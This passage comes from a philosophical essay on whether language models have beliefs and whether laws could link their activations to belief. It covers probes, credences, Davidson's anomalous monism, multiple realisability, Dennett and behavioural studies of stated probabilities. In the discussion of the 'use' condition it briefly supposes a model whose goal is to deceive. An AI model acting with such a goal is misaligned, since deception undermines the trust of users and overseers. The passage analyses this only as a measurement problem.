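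Activation oracles, a newer method that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, come closer to an open-ended log. They are language models trained to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. A researcher could ask an oracle what a model takes to be true without preparing a list of propositions. But the answer is only one model's description of another, and the researcher would need an independent way to check that the model being read has the belief.

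### Four tests and an invented candidate

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their four conditions for this kind of check. They wanted a state that could help explain why language models succeed, that guides what the models do, and that people can measure. The following example, including its results, is invented to show what each condition requires. Suppose a researcher fits a probe to sentences about capital cities and finds a direction d in layer 20 of a model. The probe turns a sentence's position along d into a score from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

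*Accuracy* requires the scores to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. Suppose the probe correctly classifies 960 of 1,000 new sentences about capitals. That is a good result, but researchers can only use settled questions for this test, and on those a direction that tracked what most Westerners believe would do equally well. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that some apparently accurate probes failed when tested on sentences containing "not".

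*Coherence* requires the scores to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence is paraphrased. The probe gives "Paris is the capital of France" 0.97 and the paraphrase "France's capital is Paris" 0.95. It gives "Paris is not the capital of France" 0.06, so the first claim and its negation add up to 1.03, close to the required 1. If "Lima is the capital of Peru" gets 0.96, the probability that both claims are true must be at least 0.93 (0.97 + 0.96 − 1) and at most 0.96. The probe gives the combined sentence 0.94, which is in that range. But it gives "Paris is the capital of France or Lima is the capital of Peru" only 0.70, when the score should be at least 0.97. In these examples, d is therefore roughly coherent for "not" and "and" but not for "or".

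A researcher can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the scores for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. But a direction that tracks what is true in some consistent fictional world would also pass the test.

*Uniformity* requires the same reading procedure to work across subjects. Without refitting, the probe classifies 92% of chemistry sentences correctly, 85% of medical ones and 61% of arithmetical ones. It would also count against uniformity if true arithmetic sentences lay at the "false" end of d, because researchers would need a different rule for reading them. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model with a separate marker for each subject might still track the truth, but it would lack a single belief-like representation. They would accept a more complicated procedure,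 such as reading longer sentences at later layers, if it worked across subjects.

*Use* requires the model to draw on the state as it would draw on a belief. The researcher asks the model to plan a visit to the French president's office, and it chooses Paris in 98 of 100 runs. When the researcher pushes the model's activations towards "false" along d as it recalls France's capital, it chooses another city in 55 runs. An equally large push in a random direction has this effect in only three. The change of city is stronger evidence of use than a change in the model's answer to "true or false?", which might show only that d controls those words.

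Use is also the hardest condition to test in general, because the behaviour a belief produces depends on the system's goals. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a model whose goal is to tell the truth and one whose goal is to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would behave very differently. A researcher who doesn't know the goal may not know which change in behaviour to look for.

### Representation without settled action

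Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models already meet many of the requirements for representation. The latest version of their paper (2026) reviews five conditions from rival theories: internal states should carry information about the world, affect the system's behaviour, support recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection.

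Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of the model's activations classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which GPT-3 was given the numerical codes for shades of red and could then match codes to names for shades of blue. They argue that training meets the selection condition because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors.

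The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Some researchers think Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour "less psychological", but still conclude that language models have robust internal representations.

They are much less sure that these representations amount to beliefs, because a belief also has to guide action. The best new evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. This behavior makes it natural to describe an agent as believing that a file contains an error and wanting to fix it. There is still reason to doubt that description, because users supply the agent's goals, many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, and training may have given them a mix of tendencies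 instead of a coherent set of desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious problem. A small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, and a state that guides behaviour under only one wording may not play the role of a belief. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this reply. They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. A law might therefore have to cover a model together with its context, not just a set of weights.

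The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which explains its changing answers, and that it sometimes says things it does not believe. This reply could explain away almost any inconsistency unless researchers had independent evidence of what the model believed. Representationalists can at least look for that evidence inside the model, which is why Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists will find the question easier than interpretationists will.

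### Degrees of belief

A model might also believe something to a degree. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models generally mean it literally, because many of them want models to report their confidence honestly. A model that imitated a well-calibrated person would give useful probabilities without reporting any confidence of its own.

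Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, but find the evidence inconclusive. A model's own reports are weak evidence, because it is trained to imitate what people say about themselves. Its abilities might depend on statistical patterns in language rather than on credences. A probe that separates true propositions from false ones might be detecting desires, if the model happened to desire the true ones more strongly. Even if the probe detected a belief-like state, that state might not assign a number to each proposition. If models have no credences, every statement that attributes one to them is mistaken.

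There is also the problem of how to measure a credence. Suppose someone asks a model whether p is true, and it gives the next token these (invented) probabilities: "Yes" 0.50, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.12, and irrelevant words 0.08. The simplest rule takes the credence to be the probability of "Yes", 0.50, but this ignores "Absolutely". Adding the two gives 0.60, but then the credences for and against p add up to only 0.80. Keeling and Street consider a third rule that corrects for this:

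credence in p = P(yes-words) / [P(yes-words) + P(no-words)] = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

This leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to p. Rewording the question can change all the numbers again, so none of these rules is a satisfactory way to infer credences from outputs.

Smolin and Wilder treat each answer as a noisy sign of one underlying number, so they don't have to choose a single rule. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance they got from all the other answers together. This makes stated probabilities look more useful than Keeling and Street feared, though the evidence is purely behavioural. But *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research in which models' stated credences broke basic rules of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing Herrmann and Levinstein's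 use condition by checking stated beliefs against decisions.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked for credences in the activations of 12 models. Their probe gave each sentence, including conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P", a probability of being true, false or neither. No more than 0.21% of the pairs they tested were exactly coherent in any model and subject. But the typical adjustment needed to make the numbers coherent was small, at about 1.5 percentage points for city locations, 5.2 for medical facts and 6.2 for word definitions. They treat these numbers as estimates of how strongly a model supports a claim, without assuming that each model has one definite set of credences.

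### A law about roles, without a threshold

Representationalism therefore allows generalisations about functional roles that hold other things being equal. The qualification is needed because role-play, an unusual prompt or a competing goal can stop a belief from having its normal effects. Researchers could apply the same tests to each new model, but they would still have to find the state that passes them.

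Such a law risks being true by definition. If believing p *is* having a state that carries the information and plays role R, no experiment could support the "if and only if". The empirical claim would be that models in class C have such a state, and that it keeps playing the role in untested conditions. A description of roles also omits differences in mechanism. Two models might use a belief in the same way throughout testing, then behave differently on an unfamiliar task because they compute it differently. Chalmers suggests adding the responsible mechanisms to the thought log where possible.

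The main difficulty is that Herrmann and Levinstein give no threshold for their four conditions, all of which come in degrees. They say only that the better a representation meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. The invented direction d does well on accuracy, fairly well on use, and unevenly on coherence and uniformity. The conditions don't determine whether d is a belief, or whether it is more belief-like than a direction with perfect coherence and half the effect on behaviour. Researchers would have to fix a threshold before the test, as they would the conditions K.

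Dies and colleagues set a threshold that depends on the model, the subject and the probe. It is the lowest "true" probability among the sentences that the probe classifies as believed, and it can be as low as about a third. A probability of 0.5 might therefore count as belief in one model but not in another.

Another option is to drop the threshold and state the law in degrees, so that a stronger or more stable belief predicts more consistent behaviour. Dies and colleagues tested a claim of this kind by pairing beliefs of similar strength but different stability, then challenging the model's answers three times in conversation. To measure a belief's stability, they took the other claims the model does not reject and calculated the share that leave the belief above the threshold when the model assumes them to be true. The less stable beliefs shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations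 of model and subject, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. Even this graded result depends on a threshold, because the stability score counts how often a belief stays above it.

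## The view that no strict law can link mechanism to belief

Better measurement may not supply the missing threshold. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson gave reasons to think that no refinement could turn a rough link between physical states and beliefs into a strict law. A second argument, which began with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is that many different physical systems might share a belief, so evidence from one model may not support any conclusion about another.

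### Three principles in apparent conflict

The first of Davidson's three principles is that mental and physical events sometimes cause one another. For example, a ship's approach causes someone watching to believe that it is approaching. The second is that whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair. The third is that there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events. These principles look inconsistent, because if a decision causes an arm to move, and a strict law covers every cause and its effect, there should be a strict law about decisions.

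Davidson keeps all three principles by pointing out that a law covers an event only under a particular description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* uses the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was also the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse, but its newsworthiness doesn't explain why the bridge fell. In the same way, a decision that moves an arm falls under a strict law only when described as a physical event. Davidson concludes that every mental event with physical causes or effects is a physical event. He called this position anomalous monism. It is monism because there is only one kind of event, and anomalous because no strict law covers events described in mental terms.

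Davidson was writing about people, but his view fits neural networks well. Suppose a language model judges that Paris is the capital of France and therefore books a train to Paris. The judgement, if there is one, is an event in the activations, and fixed arithmetic turns those activations into next-token probabilities. The event therefore falls under an exceptionless rule when a researcher describes it as a list of numbers. It doesn't follow that any such rule covers the event when the researcher describes it as a judgement.

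Critics reply that, on this view, whether a state is a belief makes no difference to what it causes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* reports an analogy from the philosopher Ted Honderich, in which green French pears make a grocer's scale read one pound. Their weight moves the scale, while their colour and nationality make no difference. Likewise, the numbers in an activation might produce the output whether or not they amount to a belief. Davidson answered that causation holds between events, however anyone describes them, but many philosophers find this implausible. The objection matters less for prediction, since a property can be a reliable sign of an effect without producing it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), which applies interpretationism to language models, gives a practical reason to keep talking about beliefs. Explaining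 someone's coffee purchase in terms of cells would be far more complex than citing a desire for coffee, and the gain in accuracy would not justify the added complexity.

### Why belief answers to different evidence

Davidson begins his case for the third principle with a failed attempt to define, without mental terms, what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. One might propose that he believes this if he says "Yes" on hearing "Is there life on Mars?" But saying "Yes" shows that belief only if he understands English, meant to make the sound, and was responding to what the question meant. Every correction to the definition adds another condition about his mind. Davidson attributes this to holism, the view that a belief affects behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires, an unlimited number of which might matter.

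The conditions K in the candidate law may have the same problem, although Davidson did not discuss such a case. Researchers can easily exclude prompts that tell a model to play a role. But a model might play a role without being told to, and to exclude those cases K would have to require that the model is not pretending, which is itself a claim about its attitudes. This objection isn't decisive, because researchers might find a pattern of activations that marks pretence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* similarly argues that unless Davidson can explain why the list of conditions must stay incomplete, a reductionist can propose a list and ask for counterexamples.

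Davidson explains this by a comparison with length. If a is longer than b, and b is longer than c, then a must be longer than c. If someone's measurements seemed to show that c was longer than a, it would make more sense to doubt the measuring method, or the rigidity of the objects, than to give up the rule, because the concept of length would have no use without it. He thinks that physical laws depend on basic rules like this one, which partly define the concepts that the laws use.

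Attitudes depend on different rules, which concern rationality. An interpreter can't assign beliefs one at a time, because each has to make sense alongside the person's other beliefs, desires and intentions. The interpreter looks for a theory that makes the person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", as far as the evidence allows. If the attitudes formed no coherent pattern, there would be nothing definite for the person to be wrong about. New evidence can also change the best interpretation of what the person said or did earlier. Davidson argues that this ideal of rationality does not constrain physical descriptions, so nothing guarantees that physical descriptions and descriptions of attitudes will continue to correspond.

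Slocum and colleagues' model used a false law of gravity to solve problems but rejected the law when criticising a text. Someone who had seen only the solved problems would probably say that the model believed the law. They might withdraw this after reading the criticism, even though the activations recorded during the physics problems would be the same. Applied to this model, Davidson's argument implies that no reading of those activations could have settled in advance whether the model believed the law.

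### What the argument denies and what it allows

Davidson accepts that mental states depend on physical ones, so that two events can't differ mentally without also differing physically. He even allows that for every mental description there may be a physical description that fits exactly the same events, perhaps a long and unhelpful list. But he denies that anyone could have good reason to trust such a match as more than roughly true. If a kind of mental event has usually accompanied a kind of physical event, that is still often a good reason to expect the same in future, and it can support explanations of particular cases.

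Davidson divides these rough generalisations into two sorts. A homonomic generalisation can be made more exact in its own vocabulary, as when a physicist corrects a rule about falling objects by adding air resistance. A heteronomic one can be made exact only in a different vocabulary. Davidson puts generalisations that link the mental and the physical in the second group. An example is the statement that a model usually believes a sentence when a certain probe scores that sentence above 0.9. Even if researchers tested this on thousands of sentences and found few exceptions, on Davidson's view they could make it exact only by replacing "believes" with a description of what the activations do next, and the result would no longer be about belief.

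The candidate law can therefore hold only ceteris paribus, because K can exclude the known sources of trouble but not every possible one. A lie detector that relied on such a law might be right almost every time. Further tests could raise confidence in the law but could not show that it has no exceptions.

### How much holism rules out

Holism alone doesn't rule out strict laws. Measuring an object's length also depends on a whole system of rules and comparisons, and there are strict laws about length. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson later denied that holism alone could support his conclusion, because every system of measurement is holistic.

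Holism threatens the simplest sort of law, which links one internal state to one belief regardless of everything else in the system. It is compatible with a law that links a model's complete internal state to its complete set of attitudes. Such a law would be hard to use, because a model that reads a new prompt will almost never be in exactly the same complete state as before. Researchers would have to find out which parts of the state mattered, and they would then again have to list the exceptions.

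Davidson says his conclusion doesn't depend on indeterminacy, the idea that several different interpretations could fit all of a person's behaviour equally well. Indeterminacy wouldn't rule out a strict law, because the law could list those interpretations as alternatives or mention only what they have in common.

The argument therefore depends mainly on rationality, and its strength depends on how much rationality belief requires. On a strong reading, an interpreter should treat the subject as being as consistent and correct as possible. On a weaker one, the subject only has to respect very basic rules of logic and meaning, and the interpreter should avoid attributing errors that make no sense. Language models fit the weaker reading better, since the probabilities that Dies and colleagues measured were usually close to coherent but almost never exactly so. But this lower requirement also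 weakens the argument, because it is more plausible that researchers could describe a modest degree of consistency in terms of activations.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to make the argument more exact. Suppose it is a necessary truth that anyone who believes p, and believes that p entails q, also believes q. If strict laws matched each of these beliefs with a physical state, one could derive this necessary truth from a physical law, and physical laws could have been different. Kim concluded that there can be no such matching laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the fault may lie in the principle about belief. Davidson did not think that people always draw the conclusions they should, and language models often fail to draw them too.

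Davidson wrote that nothing he could say on the subject "deserves to be called a proof". His argument gives good reason to expect that any law about belief will have exceptions, but it doesn't show that researchers studying a particular model must find one.

### Whether complete records help

On Davidson's view, researchers' access to every activation in a network would not be enough to solve these problems. He wrote that even someone who knew the whole physical history of the world might be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described in mental terms.

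Fodor (1974) argued in *Special Sciences* that even if brains were on the outside, scientists wouldn't know what to look for, because they lacked a theory that would sort neural events into psychological kinds. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that researchers' differing assumptions about belief, meaning and representation determine what they count as evidence. As a result, well-informed people can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

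Researchers with complete access to a model can save its state partway through a conversation, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different one. They can repeat this thousands of times without the model remembering the earlier questions, as a person would. Neither Davidson nor Fodor discusses this advantage. If attributing a belief requires seeing how it fits with many other attitudes, researchers can see much more of that pattern in a model than in a person. This should produce better rough generalisations, even if Davidson is right that they will never be strict.

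### One belief in many kinds of system

Davidson's argument applies even to a single model, while multiple realisability becomes a problem when a law has to cover several. In 1967 Putnam attacked the theory that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Its defenders would have to find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The theory was also meant to cover every other psychological state. In a passage in *Putnam on identity theory*, Putnam says it would collapse if even one psychological term applied to both a mammal and an octopus but had a different physical basis in each.

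Fodor extended the argument to most sciences other than physics, which he called the special sciences. One of his examples is Gresham's law in economics, roughly that bad money drives out good. People may exchange money using strings of beads, banknotes or cheques. A physical description that covered every possible exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". It would be an extraordinary coincidence if that list matched any category in physics. Economists can still make true and useful generalisations about money.

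Fodor also explains why such generalisations have exceptions. Take the claim that a coding agent will edit a file if it believes the file contains an error and wants the program to work. Suppose three models have this belief in three different internal forms. In two of them, the computation always leads from the belief to the edit. In the third, it fails when the file is very long. The third model is then an exception to the claim, although its arithmetic was correct at every step. Researchers could remove the exception by treating the three forms as three different beliefs, but they would lose the general claim about coding agents. Fodor thinks the special sciences are right to keep their general categories and accept the exceptions.

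He noticed that machines would strengthen the argument. If any automaton shared a psychological state with people, then a vast number of automata probably could, since engineers can build equivalent ones from almost anything. The hope of matching psychological categories with physical ones was therefore "at the mercy of progress in the field of computer simulation". McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard modern neural networks as the most plausible artificial examples so far, but leave it to later work to show that any particular network has a human capacity.

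McGrath and Russin reject some philosophers' inference that psychologists can ignore mechanisms. Their example is chess, which people can play with carved pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. Someone who already knows the rules has nothing to learn from the shape of a pawn, but someone trying to work out the rules by watching a game has good reason to notice that all the pieces in the front row look alike, because this suggests that they move in the same way. Interpretability researchers are like the second person. They can learn what a state does from how one model implements it, even if other models implement it differently.

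McGrath and Russin also criticise an attempt to avoid multiple realisability by defining brain areas according to what they do. On such a definition, a computer could have a prefrontal cortex, but this "area" could take as many physical forms as the mental state it was meant to explain. Similarly, if researchers define a circuit so broadly that every model has it, they can write a law that covers every model, but the law will describe a shared function rather than a shared mechanism.

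Early neural networks led some philosophers to a more radical conclusion. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if certain theories of the mind as a neural network were true, they would threaten the everyday assumption that people have beliefs at all, because the networks in question had no easily identifiable symbol for each belief. In reply, *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that nobody concludes that tables and chairs don't exist just because quantum physics doesn't vindicate the everyday picture of them.

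### Jade and the next model

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepts that mental states can have many physical bases, but thinks this counts against general laws of psychology. His main example is jade, which is two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite, though people once thought it was one. Suppose all the jade anyone had ever checked for color happened to be jadeite. Millions of green samples would then support the claim that jadeite is green, but they would not confirm that jade in general is green, because none of them would support any claim about nephrite.

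Kim then applies this to pain. Many philosophers define pain as having some internal state that plays a certain role. If one state plays that role in humans, another in reptiles and a third in Martians, then being in pain is the same as being in the first state or the second or the third. Anyone who thinks this list is too mixed to appear in a scientific law should therefore say the same about pain. Suppose researchers find that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious. This happens because of how human brains work, so the finding is no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim concludes that there can be separate theories of human pain and Martian pain, but no single science of both.

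Language models could raise the same problem, although Kim does not discuss them. A researcher might find a link between an internal state and belief in fifty models, all from one family. If another developer's models reach the same answers by a different mechanism, the fifty results may not support a law covering both groups, just as fifty samples of jadeite do not support a law about all jade, which also includes nephrite.

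McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*. Fodor had already suggested a way to resist it, arguing that things with very different physical structures still share many properties, some of which may support laws. He doesn't explain why different systems should share the properties that matter. Training may explain this for neural networks, since Riechers and colleagues' transformers and recurrent networks shared a geometry, which suggests that it does. Richens and colleagues' theorem covers every sufficiently competent agent, but it concerns knowledge of the environment, so it doesn't show that researchers who find a link between a state and a belief in some models can expect it in others.

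### Laws for one kind of structure

Kim's own solution is to restrict each law to systems with a particular physical structure. For every system of structure type T, he proposes, there is a law of the form

the system is in mental state B if and only if it is in physical state P,

where P can differ from one type to another. Scientists could then explain human psychology through human brains and Martian psychology through Martian brains. Kim calls this local reduction. He allows P to be a list of alternatives, in case one system can produce the same mental state in several ways.

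The corresponding law for language models would be that every model of type T under conditions K believes p if and only if it is in state M(T). Researchers would have to identify M(T) separately for each type, and success with one type would not be evidence for another.

They would also have to decide how narrow T should be. It might include all transformers, or only models with the same design, size and training data. Kim admits that even a species may be too broad, because individual brains differ and one person's brain changes over time. But types with hardly any members might not be worth studying. He thinks a science of human psychology is possible only because people happen to be physically similar enough. Neural networks may be less similar. The circuits in Chughtai and colleagues' networks varied so much with the seed that a type requiring identical circuits might contain only one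 network.

A type with one member would be less of a problem for AI than for psychology. A developer can run the same weights in millions of conversations, so a law that covered only those weights could still be very useful. But it would not answer Davidson's objection, which does not depend on differences between systems. Kim himself expects detailed psychological laws for humans to be statistical or to hold only ceteris paribus, like the laws of physiology. Once the developer trains a successor, the evidence from the old weights carries over only if both models belong to the same type, which the developer would have to establish by comparing their mechanisms.

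## The view that behaviour must come first

Some philosophers hold that a belief is a pattern in what a system does across many situations. On that view, two models with unrelated circuits can fall under the same law about belief if they behave alike in the relevant ways, so a developer would not have to compare their mechanisms.

### Three ways to predict a machine

The philosopher Daniel Dennett first set out this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981). His account starts with three stances from which people predict what an object will do. From the physical stance, they use the laws of physics and what the object is made of. From the design stance, they ignore the material and assume that the object will work as its makers intended. Most people expect an alarm clock to ring on time without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional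 stance, they treat the object as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, they predict that a chess program won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

Dennett argues that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail really is a believer. It has the beliefs included in the most predictive interpretation of it. Dennett excludes a lectern because treating it as a believer adds no predictive power. We could say that it stays put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and thinks it is already there, but everyone already knew it would stay put. He does count a thermostat, as the simplest case, and thinks it differs from a person only in degree.

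Dennett argues that describing people by their beliefs captures objective regularities that even an observer who could do all the physics might miss. He imagines Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Wall Street. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. But if they don't see that countless other motions, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, they have missed such a regularity. A researcher with a complete record of a model's activations could likewise calculate every token correctly without noticing that many different activations would have led the model to book the same train.

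### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett counts a pattern as real when the data can be described in some way that is shorter than listing every item. His example is a picture with ten rows of 90 dots, in which groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, the sender can instead state the rule and list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so the list takes about 90 bits. The saving shrinks as errors increase and disappears in pure noise.

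His next example is the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid whose cells are either on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. This law has no exceptions, but rules about larger patterns do. Shapes called gliders travel across the grid, and others called eaters destroy them. "An eater consumes a glider in four steps" is usually true, but it fails if stray debris gets in the way. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of such shapes. An observer could then predict the computer's moves by calculating the future of trillions of cells, or by working out White's best move, which would be far quicker but occasionally wrong.

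Davidson traced the exceptions to psychological generalisations to the role of rationality in belief. For Dennett, we accept these exceptions in exchange for a short description. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are and how much effort the description saves.

Dennett also disagrees with Fodor about where the pattern comes from. Fodor expects the beliefs that people see in behaviour to correspond to brain structures that have the same pattern in a purer form. Dennett replies that many small processes could together produce the pattern without any of them resembling it, just as birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics although no bird stores those principles. In *True Believers* he thought that some version of Fodor's hypothesis would probably prove correct, because nobody had found another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possible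 situations, but he insisted that it was a separate empirical claim. In his view, researchers should first find that the intentional stance works for a system and only then interpret some of its internal states as representations, because a state represents something only through its role in regulating the behaviour of such a system.

This account creates a problem for the candidate law. Dennett describes two observers who interpret the same woman differently. Both predict her behaviour well overall, but they disagree about some cases, possibly even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats as noise some of the behaviour that the other explains. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which give different numbers for the same temperature, but Dennett's two interpretations make different predictions, and he thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes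 one of them right. If so, the question of whether model m believes p will sometimes have no definite answer, even for someone who knows all of m's behaviour, and no internal state could indicate the right answer in those cases.

### What a probe can miss

Friedman and Duede also put behaviour first, but their claim is about method and doesn't rely on Dennett's account of what belief is. They think researchers can answer many practical questions about trust and safety without deciding whether models have mental states.

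They call the representationalists' procedure Common-Sense Methodology. The researcher uses separate lists of the features that define belief, desire and intention. If a candidate state satisfies exactly one list, the researcher classifies it as the attitude that list defines. Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions are one such list.

Friedman and Duede object that a state can meet the listed criteria for belief without being a belief. Their main example is acceptance, a term they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman for treating a proposition as settled for the task at hand. A coding agent might treat a backup as complete while it tidies up temporary files, but check the backup before deleting the only other copy of a database. The agent may only have accepted that the backup was complete, without believing it. Acceptances influence output, occur across topics and have to fit together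 to some degree, so they could pass much the same tests as beliefs. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the practical stakes alone, then the evidence alone.

Even that comparison can mislead. An agent that is 95% confident in the backup might also check it before a risky deletion, because a 5% chance of disaster is too high. Its behaviour would then change because it applied a stricter standard for acting, while its belief stayed the same.

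A second possibility is that beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones. Slocum and colleagues' model could be an example, since it used a false law of gravity in calculations but rejected it in critiques. A probe trained and tested in only one of those contexts would not reveal the other fragment.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. Researchers found that when Claude planned to end a line of verse with one rhyming word, another candidate still influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that Claude wasn't really committed to the first word. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves a fallback open, and that nobody can tell a fallback from weak commitment by examining the features for the two words in isolation.

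These examples show that passing a probe's test in one setting is weak evidence for a particular attitude. Internal evidence may still be useful, since researchers could also record activations while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests. They propose ecologically sensitive behavioural analysis, drawing on an argument that Krakauer and colleagues made about neuroscience. They treat a language model as a participant in a conversation, and would vary its weights and standing instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use, and the text it has accumulated. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators of agents should study the agent and its environment as one unit.

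One of their examples is an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The researchers repeated the questions after the models had debated the issue, read about it or heard arguments meant to persuade them, and found that both their stated views and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede note that one can report this result, and use it to decide how far to trust a model late in a long conversation, without claiming that the models believed anything.

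### One number behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that beliefs can support behavioural generalisations comes from Smolin and Wilder, who inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to 16 questions about each case. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each case had an unknown with two possible values: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, or whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher average result.

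Three of the 16 questions asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, or as a choice among five ranges. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%;
- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient;
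- decide whether to accept a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if not.

An agent that cares only about the expected result should switch from no to yes at the same probability in all three. If r is the cost ratio or the gain from the bet, that probability is 1/(r + 1). The values of r were 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder write the inferred degree of belief as z. For a decision a, where a = 1 means yes, they used the formula

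logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z).

Here logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The numbers α and β describe how the model responds to one kind of prompt, and stay the same from case to case. β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to answer yes. Without some restriction of this kind, any set of answers would fit the claim that one number underlies them, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode them all.

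If α were 1.39 and β were 2 for the two-to-one bet (both values are invented), a model would accept the bet 80% of the time with a belief of 0.5, half the time with a belief of 1/3, and 20% of the time with a belief of 0.2. The model's effective threshold is the halfway point, 1/3, which in this example matches the instruction. A larger β would make the switch from no to yes more abrupt.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases, then tested the formula on new ones. In one test they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict all 13 decisions, and in another they did the reverse. The most capable models scored 80% to 95% on concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Their R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain, was about 60% to 90%. Weaker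 models scored much lower on both measures, and scores rose broadly in line with general capability.

Neither a second hidden number nor a more flexible curve noticeably improved the predictions. The best models' decisions also carried little information about the true answer beyond what z provided, as one would expect if z summarised everything the model based its decisions on.

The harder test was whether the predictions would work for a kind of prompt, or a whole domain, that had played no part in the fitting. For this, Smolin and Wilder put the threshold from the instructions, τ, into the formula and used the same α and β for all three ways of presenting a decision:

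logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

They fitted this on two of the three presentations and tested it on the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. For the most capable models, the predictions almost always ranked a yes above a no, and R² stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Predictions for weaker models worsened much more.

This resembles a law about belief and action. It specifies how a belief and an instruction together determine the probability of an act, and it holds in subjects where nobody had fitted it. But Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β separately for each model, so one model's values may not predict what another will do. The form of the equation does seem to recur among capable models.

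The formula also helps interpret some inconsistent behaviour. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Their answers still rose with z within each presentation, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models have degrees of belief but don't convert them into decisions on a consistent scale. Separating belief from threshold could also help show whether the coding agent checks its backup because of a stricter threshold or a weaker belief, since the two would affect its other answers differently.

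These results cover only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers. The prompts also asked the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could have written out a fresh estimate each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. That would make its answers consistent even if it had no settled view beforehand. An interpretationist can count that as belief, but a researcher looking for an internal state M might find only a computation that the model repeats each time it is prompted. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

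### Whose belief it is

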